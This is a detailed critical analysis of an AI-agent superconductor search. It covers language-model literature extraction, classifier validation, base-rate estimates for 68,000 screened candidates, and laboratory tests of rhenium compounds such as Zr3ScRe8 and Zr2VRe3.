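Molybdenum nitride (MoN) is a good test of the procedure because it has several crystal forms. Li and colleagues publish only the final values for it, so the intermediate answers here come from applying the rules to invented papers.

1. The agent takes a hexagonal form of MoN from the database. Elements-T predicts a Tc of 33.8 K, well above the 4 K cut-off.
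2. The agent retrieves three papers. Paper A reports a Tc of 5 K for this form, and paper B reports 13.8 K for another hexagonal form. Paper C describes how to make MoN powder and mentions the Tc of magnesium diboride in its introduction.
3. GPT-5.4 reads each paper. For A it answers that the material superconducts at 5 K and that the structure matches. For B it answers that the material superconducts but that the structure does not match. For C it answers "not tested".
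4. The second prompt combines the three answers. Only paper A counts, so the verdict is "y" with a Tc of 5 K.
5. If paper A describes a synthesis within the limits, the full answer reads: y,5,y,n,y,y,hexagonal WC-type. (WC is tungsten carbide, which has the same arrangement of atoms.)
6. The agent repeats the reading twice more, and a person checks the positive result.

If the agent had found only papers B and C, the verdict would have been "have not been proved". Without the structure rule, the agent could have recorded 13.8 K for a crystal that superconducts at 5 K.

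### 158, 385 and 981

From its reading, the agent classified 158 crystals as superconductors and 385 as non-superconductors, and left 981, about two-thirds of the total, as "unverified". An unverified crystal may never have been tested, or only another form of it may have been. The agent may also have failed to find the right paper or to interpret it.

The positives are more trustworthy than the negatives. In their methods, Li and colleagues describe checking every positive by hand but mention no such check for the negatives. They also merge the three readings by keeping every positive and every negative that any of them produced. This works well for positives, because extra readings find more superconductors and the hand check removes mistakes, but a single wrong "n" could be enough to list an untested material as a non-superconductor.

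### What three readings missed

Li and colleagues tested the reading by comparing each run with the final list of 158 superconductors. The three runs found 143, 144 and 145 of them, or about 91% each, and together found 154, or 97.5%. These figures measure recall, the share of the listed superconductors that the model found, though Li and colleagues call them accuracy. They do not report how many of GPT-5.4's positives the hand check rejected, so its rate of false positives is unknown.

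GPT-5.4 missed four superconductors in all three runs: BW, Zr2Ir, CaSi2 and V3Pb. It overlooked V3Pb in the textbook table. It missed the other three because the files gave primitive unit cells while the papers gave conventional ones. A primitive cell is the smallest repeating block of a crystal. Crystallographers often use a conventional cell instead, which shows the crystal's symmetry clearly but may contain several copies of that block.

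For example, the conventional cell of niobium nitride (NbN) is a cube with edges of about 4.39 Å and contains 8 atoms. Its primitive cell has edges of about 3.10 Å and angles of 60 degrees, and contains 2 atoms. Both cells describe the same crystal, but their edges differ by 29%, so the 5% limit used to separate polymorphs can also reject a correct match.

The agent already includes pymatgen, which can convert one cell into the other and compare the two structures, so GPT-5.4 would only need to copy the cell and the atomic positions from the paper.

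More readings by the same model would probably help little, because GPT-5.4 evidently tends to fail on the same compounds each time. If the three runs made independent mistakes, the chance of all three missing a given superconductor would be about 0.07%. The expected number of such misses among 158 superconductors would then be about 0.1, but the actual number was four.

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the unverified materials a second review, which is presumably how the four were found. But the 158 include only superconductors found during the process, so a superconductor doesn't lower the score if both models missed it or the agent never retrieved its paper. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may overlook evidence in preprints and in publications in languages other than English.

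Later in the search, the agent removed 41 of the 314 unverified materials that the classifier favoured, because they were already known to be superconductors or non-superconductors. Li and colleagues do not explain why these 41 were still unverified. Some may share only a formula with a known material, but others may be compounds that the agent's readings missed.

Experts could test this directly by searching the literature for 100 of the 981, chosen at random. If they found no known superconductors in that sample, the whole group would probably contain fewer than about 30.

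### Errors in similar databases

Several other teams now use language models to collect data on superconductors. *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction* (2026) extracts eight measured properties from preprints, including Tc and the magnetic fields a superconductor can withstand. It criticises earlier efforts for covering only Tc or going largely unchecked against reference data.

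The most detailed check is Lu's *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (2026). The model in that project read about 26,000 papers and proposed 19,576 records. Of these, 8,076 named something that isn't a superconductor, an error that Lu considers typical of a model reading a reference list. Automatic checks then removed values that did not appear word for word in the paper, that belonged to another material, or that the paper described as calculated. After duplicates were merged, the database had 3,137 records.

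Two further language models then checked 500 of these records against the full papers. The first judged that 93.4% had a value that appeared in the paper and belonged to the right material. The second put the figure at 91.8%. Some of the errors that turned up are the ones the Elements Claw prompts try to prevent:

- At one stage, the database had the 39 K of magnesium diboride as the Tc of a cuprate, because one paragraph gave both.
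- It also had 109 K for bulk iron selenide (FeSe), which superconducts near 8 K. The higher value belongs to a single layer on another crystal.
- One record gave FeSe a Tc of 6.5 K, from a sentence reporting that the films did not superconduct down to 6.5 K.
- Of 38 values that the first model identified as calculated, the database listed 15 as measured.

Lu measures how many of the records are right, while Li and colleagues measure how many of the known superconductors their model found. Elements Claw's positives were checked by hand, so they should be more reliable than the records in the audit, where the judges were themselves language models. Its negatives had no comparable check. If 7% of them were wrong, roughly the error rate in the audit, that would mean 27 wrong labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that language models can invent facts while reading.

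Lu also stores the sentence each value came from, so anyone can check a record in seconds. The seven items in Elements Claw's answer don't include this sentence. Adding it would make it practical to check the 385 negatives by hand.

### The 66 missing from SuperCon3D

Of the 158 superconductors, 92 were already in SuperCon3D and 66 were not. Li and colleagues reasonably treat the 66 as evidence that the agent can recover scattered knowledge. In a few places, though, they write that the 66 are missing from SuperCon, which is a much larger claim because SuperCon has several times as many entries as SuperCon3D. The 66 include well-known superconductors such as NbN, Nb3Al and V3Ga. SuperCon3D lacked a record that joined their measured Tc to a crystal structure, and the agent supplied it.

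At least two entries need rechecking. The list gives AlV2N a cubic structure, but the paper it cites describes a layered superconductor, and layered crystals are rarely cubic. If the structures do differ, the answer should not have been "y" under the prompt's rule. The list also includes KOs3O2, but the title of its source names KOs2O6. This may be a typing error, but if the structure file also has the wrong formula, Elements-T made its prediction for the wrong crystal.

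The list also includes three hydrides, PrH9, NdH9 and BaH12, that exist only at pressures around a million atmospheres. BaH12 has the highest measured Tc of the 66, but the list gives no pressure for it. These compounds are real superconductors, but nobody could use them at ordinary pressure or make them in an ordinary laboratory.

Four formulas appear both among the 66 and among the 53 candidates that the agent later put forward as unreported superconductors:

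| Formula | Known form: predicted Tc (K) | Known form: measured Tc (K) | Candidate: predicted Tc (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NbRu | 10.2 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| TaRu | 8.1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| TaBRu | 6.8 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| BW | 8.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

The predictions differ, so the two lists must refer to different structures. This follows the rules, since evidence about one polymorph doesn't settle the question for another. But a chemist who made NbRu and found it superconducts would have to show which polymorph was responsible before calling it a discovery.

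### Precision rises with predicted Tc

Elements-T has a precision of 29% across the 543 materials with a verdict. Precision rises from 15.9% in the lowest range of predicted Tc to 72.4% above 15 K. The 72.4% figure is probably based on few materials. Li and colleagues don't give the count, but the smallest group that yields this figure is 21 superconductors out of 29. With a group that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 85%.

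The share of superconductors may also be lower among materials that nobody has tested. Researchers are more likely to publish a new superconductor than a failed test, and they tend to test the most promising compounds first. Both habits raise the share among materials with a verdict. It could be much lower among the other 981, which are the ones that matter in a search for new superconductors.

A high predicted Tc is a better sign that a material superconducts than that its actual Tc is high. Eleven of the 66 entries have a predicted Tc above 15 K, but none of those eleven has a measured Tc above 15 K. Their predicted Tc averages 20.8 K, and their measured Tc averages 7.6 K. The four entries with the highest measured Tc, from 15 K to 20 K, all have a predicted Tc between 6 K and 12 K.

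Elements-T is also inconsistent at ranking polymorphs. For the two forms of ZrPRu, it correctly predicts a higher Tc for the one that superconducts at 11.6 K than for the one that does so at 3.7 K. For MoN, it predicts the highest Tc for the form with the lowest measured Tc.

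## The trained classifier and the screening of 2.4 million crystals

Elements-T predicted a Tc above 4 K for 158 materials that superconduct and for 385 that don't, so the agent needed a second tool to tell the two groups apart. Li and colleagues trained the classifier, Elements-C, on labels that the language models had extracted from published papers. They used it first to cut the 981 unverified materials to a shortlist of 53, and later to help screen 2.4 million crystals from databases. The 68,000 candidates in the announcement are the crystals that passed both tools, so that number depends heavily on the classifier.

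### From 543 materials to 3,164 entries

The labels cover only 543 materials, few enough for a network with a billion parameters to memorise. Li and colleagues enlarged the set by keeping every version of each crystal structure they found in the papers. Versions differ because two laboratories that measure the same compound rarely get exactly the same cell dimensions and atomic positions. If one paper gives the edge of a cubic cell as 4.39 Å and another gives 4.38 Å, the set includes both. This turned the 158 superconductors into 1,138 entries and the 385 non-superconductors into 2,026.

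The extra entries should help make the network less sensitive to small differences between measurements, but they add no new materials. They also give more weight to compounds that many groups have studied.

Li and colleagues divided the structures roughly nine to one between training and validation, keeping all versions of a structure in the same set. A random split of the entries would have made the test unreliable, because one version of niobium nitride could have been in the training set and another in the validation set.

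| | Superconductor entries | Non-superconductor entries |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 983 | 1,865 |
| Validation | 155 | 161 |

For each entry, Elements-C produces a raw number x, which a standard formula turns into a score p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training reduces a penalty called binary cross-entropy. For a material with score p, the penalty is −ln(p) if it is a superconductor and −ln(1 − p) if it is not. A superconductor with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most.

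### The validation result and the AUC

At a threshold of 0.5, Elements-C correctly identified 153 of the 155 superconductor entries and misclassified 7 of the 161 others as superconductors. Its precision was therefore 95.6% (153 of 160 positive predictions).

Li and colleagues also report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.996 in a figure, which they shorten to 0.99 in the text. The curve shows how many superconductors a classifier finds, and how many false alarms it raises, as its threshold becomes more lenient. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen superconductor higher than a randomly chosen non-superconductor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

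Suppose three superconductors score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two non-superconductors score 0.6 and 0.1. They form six pairs of a superconductor and a non-superconductor. The superconductor scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83. The validation entries form 24,955 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.996 means that about 100 of them are in the wrong order.

### How hard the test was

These are excellent scores, but the test was small. The 316 validation entries are versions of roughly 54 crystals, about 16 superconductors (one-tenth of 158) and 38 non-superconductors (one-tenth of 385). A classifier that recognised all 16 superconductors could still have a true success rate as low as 80%. The 7 false alarms could all be versions of one or two crystals, in which case the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%.

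Li and colleagues used the same entries to decide when to stop training, keeping the version of the network with the lowest validation penalty. They report no test on untouched data, so the scores are probably a little too high.

A bigger problem is that closely related materials can fall on both sides of the split. Of the 66 superconductors missing from SuperCon3D, eight share a cubic structure known as A15, including Nb3Al, Nb3Si, V3Ga and V3Pb. NbC and TaC share another. A network trained on seven A15 superconductors could accept an eighth mainly because it resembles them. Polymorphs of one formula can also fall on opposite sides. The supplement refers to 158 unique "compositions", but the 66 alone include three forms of MoN and two each of ZrPRu and ZrRh. Holding back whole families from training, such as every A15 compound, would show how well Elements-C handles unfamiliar kinds of material.

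The negatives may also include some easy cases, because the language model could label typical insulators as non-superconductors without a test. There may not be many, since all 385 had a predicted Tc above 4 K, and Elements-T, which also learned band gaps, should predict a Tc near zero for most insulators. Recalculating the AUC with only metals among the negatives would show whether insulators affect it.

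Because of the 4 K filter, Elements-C never trained on crystals with a predicted Tc below 4 K, so its scores for them mean little. This does no harm as long as the agent requires a crystal to pass both tools, as it did in the large screening.

Some of the labels are probably wrong too, mostly the negative ones, which nobody checked by hand. A few of the seven false alarms could be real superconductors that were mislabeled.

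### When superconductors are rare

Nearly half of the validation entries were superconductors. The share is much lower in a large database, so a positive result there is less likely to be correct, even if the classifier's false positive and false negative rates stay the same.

As an illustration, suppose that 2% of 100,000 crystals superconduct. The 2% is an assumption, and the error rates are those from the validation.

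- Of the 2,000 superconductors, Elements-C would find 98.7%, or about 1,970.
- Of the 98,000 other crystals, it would wrongly accept 4.3%, or about 4,260.
- It would therefore accept about 6,230 crystals, of which 32% would be real superconductors.

Precision has fallen from 95.6% to about a third because there are now 49 non-superconductors for every superconductor, so even a small error rate produces many false positives. The AUC would stay at 0.996 because it compares one superconductor with one non-superconductor at a time, regardless of how common each is. A high AUC therefore doesn't show how many candidates on a list are real superconductors.

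### The 53-candidate shortlist

Elements-C accepted 314 of the 981 unverified materials, or 32%, which is close to the 35% of its training entries that were superconductors. The rates may be close because the unverified materials resemble the verified ones. But a classifier also tends to reproduce the proportions in its training data, so the 32% is poor evidence of how many of the 981 superconduct.

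The agent mapped the 981 materials using only statistics on each material's elements, such as averages of their properties, and not its crystal structure. The mapping method, t-SNE, produces axes with no physical meaning, so the line the agent drew to mark off the promising region was a matter of convenience.

Li and colleagues point to the clear boundary between accepted and rejected materials on this map. Because the map leaves out crystal structure, the boundary can be clear only if Elements-C's classifications depend largely on composition. A much simpler model that uses only the formula might therefore do nearly as well, as a support vector machine did for measured Tc, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison. The pattern on the map also resembles Bernd Matthias's old advice to avoid oxygen.

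The filters described earlier reduced the 314 materials to 53. The agent removed 41 materials because it was already known whether they superconduct. Elements-C had accepted all 41, so the number that are real superconductors would have been a useful test of its precision outside the validation set, but Li and colleagues don't report it.

The 53 materials have predicted Tc values from 4.1 K to 13.3 K. Their scores range from 0.527 for molybdenum disulphide (MoS2) to 0.986 for Hf21Re25 and Zr2VRe3, and 29 of them score at least 0.9. About 46 of the 53 would superconduct if the scores were true probabilities, meaning, for example, that nine out of ten materials with a score of 0.9 superconduct. Li and colleagues don't test whether this holds.

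There is good reason to expect fewer than 46 of the 53 shortlisted compounds to superconduct. Fifteen contain a rare-earth element, such as terbium, neodymium or holmium, whose atoms are usually magnetic. Magnetic atoms tend to break Cooper pairs, and only a few compounds of these elements superconduct. Elements-C still gave TbSi2 a score of 0.978 and TmRe2 a score of 0.967. It gave Zr2VRe3 its joint-highest score on the shortlist, but that compound failed in the laboratory. This weakens the claim by Li and colleagues that Elements-C can bridge the gap between idealised calculations and real samples, since they use Zr2VRe3 to show the size of that gap.

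Among compounds containing zirconium or rhenium, the agent ranked Hf21Re25, Zr2VRe3 and Zr21Re25 highest, and these suggest the two systems that the search explored next. Hf21Re25 and Zr21Re25 suggest hafnium–zirconium–rhenium, because hafnium and zirconium are so chemically similar that one can often replace the other in a crystal. Zr2VRe3 suggests the second system, zirconium–vanadium–rhenium.

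This choice depended heavily on the request for zirconium or rhenium. Nb5N6, a niobium nitride, had the highest predicted Tc on the shortlist and a score of 0.977, but it contains neither element. A classifier tested on about 54 crystals can't reliably distinguish a score of 0.977 from one of 0.986.

### Four formulas on both lists

The agent's predictions for NbRu, TaRu, TaBRu and BW differ between the list of 53 candidates and the list of 66 known superconductors, so the two lists must use different structure files for these compounds. The files may describe different polymorphs, but two measurements of the same crystal also give slightly different files. Li and colleagues list the symmetry of the 66 known superconductors but not of the 53 candidates.

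BW, tungsten boride, is the most likely to be a second polymorph rather than a duplicate. Its predicted Tc is 8.9 K in one list and 5.0 K in the other, a large difference for two predictions about the same crystal. The known superconductor is orthorhombic, and BW also has a known tetragonal form. But GPT-5.4 failed to recognise BW in the literature because the paper used a different unit cell, and the same mistake could have left a duplicate among the unverified materials.

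The predictions for NbRu are closer, at 10.2 K and 9.3 K. The known superconductor is tetragonal, and the paper cited for it deals with alloys that change structure. If the candidate is a form that turns into the tetragonal one on cooling, a chemist could not test it at low temperature. Pymatgen could compare each pair of files in seconds.

### 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours

After the first laboratory successes, the agent ran Elements-T and Elements-C on all 2.4 million distinct "stable" crystals from the data used to train Elements. The run took 28 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, or about 24 crystals a second.

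A single H20 GPU could screen all 2.4 million crystals in less time than the two-day DFT calculation for Zr2VRe3. Li and colleagues put the speed-up at nearly 80,000 times, based on just under two seconds for a single crystal. At the rate of the large screening, it is closer to four million times. Neither figure includes the 18,300 GPU-hours spent training Elements or the thousands of DFT calculations used to train Elements-T, but a model needs training only once.

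The screening left 68,000 crystals, or 2.8% of those screened. Li and colleagues call them "high-confidence" candidates in their abstract and "potential" ones in their results, and the *ElementsClaw* abstract also uses "high-confidence". Both terms mean only that a crystal has a predicted Tc above 4 K and an Elements-C score above 0.5.

The list of 68,000 crystals is also much less selective than the shortlist of 53. Li and colleagues don't mention removing known superconductors, toxic elements or compounds that are hard to make. If these filters removed the same share of the 68,000 as they did of the 314, about 11,000 crystals would remain. The list can also include crystals that would fail the agent's 0.05 eV stability test for formula queries, because some of the source databases allow crystals up to 0.08 eV per atom above the hull and others have no limit.

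Many of the 68,000 candidates are also closely related. For example, Zr3ScRe8, ZrScRe4, ZrSc3Re8, LuZrRe4 and TmZrRe4 share the same rhenium framework and have a predicted Tc above 9 K. If the models are wrong about this framework, they are probably wrong about most of the compounds that share it, so the list contains far fewer than 68,000 independent predictions.

The supplement shows the 49 candidates with the highest predicted Tc, excluding compounds that contain hydrogen or boron. Li and colleagues don't explain the exclusion. Both elements are light, which favours a high Tc, so their compounds would probably have taken many of the top places. The team didn't choose Zr3ScRe8 by working down this ranking.

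### How many of the 68,000 might be real

The base-rate calculation can give a rough answer, but it needs the share of superconductors among the crystals that passed the 4 K filter, which nobody knows. Among the 543 materials with a verdict the share was 29%, which is probably too high for untested crystals. The table tries this share and two lower ones, using the validation error rates:

| Assumed share of superconductors above 4 K | Share of the 68,000 that would be real | Crystals that must have passed the 4 K filter |
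|---|---|---|
| 29% | 90% | 210,000 |
| 10% | 72% | 490,000 |
| 2% | 32% | 1.1 million |

The last column follows from the other numbers, because if fewer of the crystals are superconductors, more crystals must go in for 68,000 to come out. Li and colleagues don't report how many crystals passed the 4 K filter, although they must have the number. It would rule out at least some of these rows. For instance, a figure near a million would mean that Elements-T predicts that almost half of all the crystals superconduct above 4 K, which is hard to believe.

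Even the lowest figure in that column is surprising. In the first search, only 2% of crystals passed the 4 K filter. At that rate, about 50,000 of the 2.4 million would have passed, fewer than the 68,000 that passed both tools. The crystals in the large screening must therefore have passed the filter more often. These databases may contain more metallic compounds, or Elements-T may overestimate Tc more often for crystals that exist only in a computer. In the second case, the share of real superconductors would be lower than in the first search.

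The error rates could also be higher in the screening, because Elements-C was trained on crystals from published experiments and a small kagome collection, while the screening included many crystals that nobody has made. The validation set is too small to rule out that the classifier wrongly accepts 13% of non-superconductors instead of 4.3%. At 13%, the shares in the table would fall to 76%, 46% and 13%.

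On this evidence, anywhere from about one in eight to nine in ten of the listed crystals could be superconductors, though the upper end looks optimistic. The estimates also assume that the crystals can be made, and they count a crystal as a superconductor even if its Tc is far below the prediction. The list could still be useful at the lower end, because it would contain about 9,000 superconducting crystals, compared with the 11,949 superconducting compositions that Chen and colleagues found in SuperCon.

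A random sample would narrow the range quickly. The agent could use its existing prompts to search the literature for 1,000 of the 68,000 crystals and count the known superconductors and non-superconductors. Running DFT on 100 of them would take about 200 computer-days, a modest job for a cluster, but would test the models only against theory. The laboratory results can't replace a random sample because the team chose what to make from a narrow group of rhenium-rich compounds.

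### The public database

DAMO Academy has put the results online. According to 赵, the database covers all 2.4 million crystals and is free for researchers to use. About 97% of them are crystals the agent did not select as candidates. One of the preprint's authors has also posted a dataset called Elements-data-all on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

With access to the rejected crystals, a chemist who knows that a compound superconducts can check whether the agent missed it, and enough of these checks would show which kinds of superconductor the agent tends to overlook. Given the predictions for every crystal, other groups could also set a stricter threshold or combine the results with a newer stability model.

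Neither 赵 nor Li and colleagues say which values come with each crystal. To choose a compound to make, a chemist would need at least the full structure, the predicted Tc, the Elements-C score, the energy above hull and the source database. The structure matters most, and the source database would help show whether anyone has made the crystal.

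## Laboratory tests of eight compositions

Li and colleagues made eight compositions, all containing rhenium, and cooled them to test whether they superconduct. They expected seven to superconduct, and six showed a transition. The eighth, HfZrRe, was a control. The agent had rejected it as unstable, and the team made it to see whether it would separate into other compounds.

The evidence is stronger for some of the six than for others. Two samples kept a magnetic field out of more than 90% of their volume, while another kept it out of only 3%.

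### Arc melting

Rhenium melts at nearly 3,200 °C, which is too hot for an ordinary furnace, so the team used an electric arc. They weighed high-purity metal powders in a glove box filled with argon to keep out oxygen, and pressed the mixture into 3-gram pellets. They melted each pellet under argon on a copper hearth. Cold water running through the hearth keeps the copper solid and makes the metal on top freeze quickly once the arc stops. A single melt can leave the elements unevenly mixed, so the team turned each ingot over and remelted it at least eight times.

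Fast cooling can trap a mixture that would have become a single compound if kept hot for longer. Chemists often anneal such samples by holding the solid at high temperature for days. Li and colleagues report no annealing.

Their list of starting powders also omits scandium, which Zr3ScRe8 needs, probably by oversight. Scandium is the hardest of these metals to arc-melt because it boils at about 2,800 °C, below the melting point of rhenium, so some of it may have evaporated. Weighing the ingot before and after melting would show how much, but the team does not report doing so.

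### X-ray diffraction

The team shone X-rays on powder from each sample to identify what had formed. A crystal's structure determines the angles at which it scatters X-rays strongly, and how strongly it scatters them at each angle. In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would give, then adjusts the cell dimensions and atomic positions until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible. The remaining mismatch was about 5% for Zr4VRe7 and 6% for Hf21Re25 and Zr3ScRe8, which is good for a laboratory instrument.

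X-rays scatter from electrons, so the method distinguishes two elements well only if their atoms have very different numbers of electrons. Zirconium, with 40, is easy to tell from rhenium, with 75, but hafnium has 72, so a rhenium atom on a hafnium site barely changes the pattern. A few per cent of another compound can also be hidden by the background, so a sample that Li and colleagues call "near-single-phase" may still contain enough of an impurity to make a test for superconductivity misleading.

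### The shielding fraction

A thin, continuous path of a superconducting impurity can bring a sample's resistance to zero, so the team also measured how much of each sample keeps out a magnetic field. They packed powder into a small cylindrical capsule, applied an alternating field along its axis and recorded the response.

The test measures the magnetic susceptibility, χ, which is the sample's magnetisation divided by the applied field. In the units used here, 4πχ is 0 for a material that doesn't respond to the field and −1 for one that keeps it out completely. A value of −0.4 means that about 40% of the sample's volume is shielded from the field.

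Raw measurements can go below −1, which would mean more than the whole sample is shielding. This happens because a superconductor pushes field lines aside, and they crowd together around its edges. The sample then sits in a stronger field than the instrument applied and responds more strongly. The effect is small for a long needle pointing along the field and large for a flat disc lying across it. A perfectly shielding sphere gives −1.5.

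Physicists correct for this with a demagnetisation factor, N, which runs from 0 for the needle to 1 for the disc. For a cylinder of height H and diameter D, Li and colleagues use

N = 1 / (1 + 1.6 × H/D)

and then calculate

corrected 4πχ = measured 4πχ / (1 − N × measured 4πχ)

For Zr3ScRe8 the measured value is −1.49. The published figures imply an N of about 0.42, which fits a cylinder slightly shorter than it is wide. The corrected value is

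−1.49 / (1 + 0.42 × 1.49) = −0.92

so the shielding fraction is 92%.

The correction is largest for strong signals. It changes the value for HfZrRe4 from −2.00 to −0.94, and a 10% error in N would move that result by about five percentage points. Sample shape makes almost no difference for Hf21Re25, which measured −0.033.

Even a corrected fraction is only a guide to the superconducting volume. Shielding currents flow near the surface of a grain, so a grain with a superconducting skin and an ordinary core can count as fully superconducting. The fraction can be too low in very fine powder, because a magnetic field always penetrates a thin layer at the surface, and that layer takes up much of each grain. The formula also treats the powder as a solid cylinder, although packed powder has gaps.

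### Results

The measured Tc values below come from the magnetic tests, and the shielding fractions are corrected. "Above 4" means a compound passed the agent's 4 K filter.

| Composition | How the agent arrived at it | Predicted Tc (K) | Measured Tc (K) | Shielding fraction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | Analogue of earlier successes | Above 9 | 6.5 | 92% | Superconducts |
| HfZrRe4 | Generated structure | Above 4 | 5.9 | 94% | Superconducts |
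| HfZr3Re8 | Generated structure | Above 4 | 5.9 | 24% | Superconducts |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | Generated structure | Above 4 | 5.7 | 24% | Superconducts |
| Zr4VRe7 | GNoME entry with a different structure | – | 3.5 | 57% | Superconducts |
| Hf21Re25 | Untested entry in MPDS | 6.91 | 2.5 | 3% | Shows a transition, bulk superconductivity unproven |
| Zr2VRe3 | Kagome database, high predicted Tc | 11.07 | None in bulk | 0.3% or 1% | Failed |
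| HfZrRe | Rejected as unstable, made as a control | – | – | – | Separated into several phases |

The preprint reports inconsistent shielding fractions for two compounds. For Zr4VRe7, the main text gives more than 70% at 2 K, but the supplement lists 68% before correction and 57% after. For Zr2VRe3, the main text gives 0.3%, but the caption to the magnetic curve gives about 1%. Neither discrepancy changes the outcome for the compound, because a trace impurity could account for 1% shielding but not 57%.

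The two values of 24% are stranger, because HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8 are separate samples, yet the supplement gives both of them −0.27 before correction and −0.24 after it. The other samples range from 3% to 94%, so the match is either a coincidence or a copying error. The value is also low for samples that were supposedly almost pure, since a pure superconductor cooled well below its Tc should shield nearly all of its volume. HfZrRe4, which lies between them in composition, shields 94%. The grains in the other two samples may have been finer, or the samples may have been less uniform than their X-ray patterns suggest.

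The predicted Tc was too high wherever it can be compared with a measurement. It was 2.8 times the measured value for Hf21Re25 and at least 1.4 times for Zr3ScRe8. The agent's searches kept only materials with a predicted Tc above 4 K, but the measured Tc values of Zr4VRe7 and Hf21Re25 were below that.

### Four routes to a compound

The agent identified the four announced superconductors in different ways. In *达摩院AI自主发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证*, the Chinese technology news outlet TMTPost (2026) described Hf21Re25 as an overlooked material. Its structure was already in MPDS, but the agent found no paper that settled whether the material superconducts.

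For Zr4VRe7, the X-ray pattern fits the hexagonal structure that the agent predicted. The GNoME dataset lists an orthorhombic structure, in which the three edges of the unit cell meet at right angles and differ in length. Li and colleagues present this as correcting an error in the dataset, and the correction is useful to anyone who wants to make the compound. But the experiment doesn't rule out that GNoME's structure has the lowest energy when the atoms are perfectly ordered. GNoME assigns every atom to a definite site and calculates energies at absolute zero, while an ingot that cooled quickly from a melt may have vanadium scattered at random over several sites. X-rays show the average structure of such a crystal, which can look more symmetric than any ordered version of it.

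Elements-G generated the structure of HfZrRe4, so the agent didn't need a database entry for it. This is the most demanding of the four routes because the tools had to predict the structure, stability and superconductivity correctly. The HfZrRe4 sample also had the highest shielding fraction of all the samples.

The fourth compound, Zr3ScRe8, came from a search of the 68,000 candidates for relatives of the compounds that had already worked. A relative had to keep the hexagonal structure and leave the rhenium layers unchanged, because replacing atoms in those layers had tended to weaken or destroy superconductivity. Replacing zirconium had done little harm. Five compounds stood out, three of them made of zirconium, scandium and rhenium, and the agent picked the one of those three with the highest predicted Tc. The X-ray fit put scandium on the zirconium sites, as the search required, and the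 compound has the highest Tc of the six.

### Six samples, four discoveries

Six samples showed a superconducting transition, but the announcement counted four new superconductors. The difference comes from HfZrRe4, HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8, which vary only in their ratio of hafnium to zirconium (1:1, 1:3 and 3:1, respectively). In the April version of their preprint, Li and colleagues call them substitutional solid solutions, crystals in which atoms of one element replace those of another without changing the structure type.

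A chemist could make any number of such samples by changing the ratio slightly, so counting each as a discovery would inflate the total. The team was right to count the three as one. The Tc values of the three samples differ by only 0.2 K, which also suggests that they are a single material with an adjustable composition.

In its generated structures, Elements-G places hafnium on some sites and zirconium on others, whereas in a solid solution the two usually mix at random over the same sites. The agent got the framework right, and the measured pattern fits it closely, but the sample may not have the exact arrangement of hafnium and zirconium shown in the model.

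### Why the temperatures changed

Early reports of the work gave a Tc of 6.8 K for Zr3ScRe8 and 6.7 K for HfZrRe4, while later reports give 6.5 K and 5.9 K. The earlier values are the temperatures at which electrical resistance begins to fall, and the later ones come from the magnetic tests.

For the resistance measurements, the team cut thin slices from the ingots, polished them and attached four copper wires with silver paste. Two wires carry the current and the other two measure the voltage, so the resistance of the contacts doesn't affect the result. The preprint gives resistance data for four compounds:

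| Compound | Resistance begins to fall (K) | Resistance reaches zero (K) | Magnetic Tc (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| HfZrRe4 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Zr4VRe7 | 5.1 | Below 3 | 3.5 |
| Hf21Re25 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Li and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a continuous superconducting path forms before most of the sample begins to expel the field, so resistance should vanish at a slightly higher temperature than the magnetic Tc. That often happens, but their data show it only for HfZrRe4. In the other three compounds, resistance reaches zero below the magnetic Tc.

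A simpler explanation that fits all four is that samples vary slightly from place to place, so some regions superconduct at higher temperatures than others. Resistance starts to fall when the first few regions superconduct, and the magnetic signal becomes visible once enough of them do, whether or not they have joined into a continuous path. The two tests also used different material, since one needs a solid slice and the other a powder.

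Zr4VRe7 has the broadest transition, with more than 2 K between the point where resistance starts to fall and the point where it reaches zero. This suggests an uneven ingot, perhaps with less vanadium in some places. In such a sample, 5.1 K applies only to the regions with the highest transition temperatures. Switching to the magnetic values was more honest, though it lowered the headline figures.

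### Zr2VRe3, a confident prediction that failed

Elements-T predicted a Tc of 11.07 K for Zr2VRe3, the second-highest on the agent's shortlist of 53, and Elements-C scored it 0.986. Li and colleagues also ran a full quantum calculation of its vibrations and electron–phonon coupling. They write that this result was also promising, but they give only the formula and settings, not the calculated λ or Tc.

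The compound formed as intended, but its resistance stayed above zero down to 2 K, the lowest temperature in the test. A faint magnetic transition appeared at about 8.5 K, in at most 1% of the sample's volume. The sample could still superconduct below 2 K, but the test rules out a Tc of 11 K.

That faint signal appears at 8.5 K, the highest transition temperature in any of the team's samples. Shielding fractions are useful here because a group that looked for a drop in the magnetic curve without checking its size might have announced Zr2VRe3 as its best superconductor.

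Li and colleagues convincingly attribute the 8.5 K signal to a trace impurity. One per cent of another compound is too little to show up reliably in a laboratory X-ray pattern. They do not identify the impurity, but ZrV2 is an obvious candidate because it contains two of the sample's three elements and superconducts at roughly this temperature.

An impurity can't explain why the other 99% of the sample failed to superconduct. The researchers attribute that failure to magnetic vanadium atoms, which is plausible, but they report no measurement showing that vanadium is magnetic in this crystal.

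Zr4VRe7 makes the explanation harder to accept as it stands. One in twelve of its atoms is vanadium, yet it still superconducts at 3.5 K. Strongly magnetic atoms suppress superconductivity at much lower concentrations. In lanthanum, for instance, about 1% gadolinium removes most of the superconductivity. Vanadium is therefore probably not strongly magnetic in Zr4VRe7. It might be strongly magnetic in Zr2VRe3, where it makes up one atom in six and has different neighbours, but someone would have to check.

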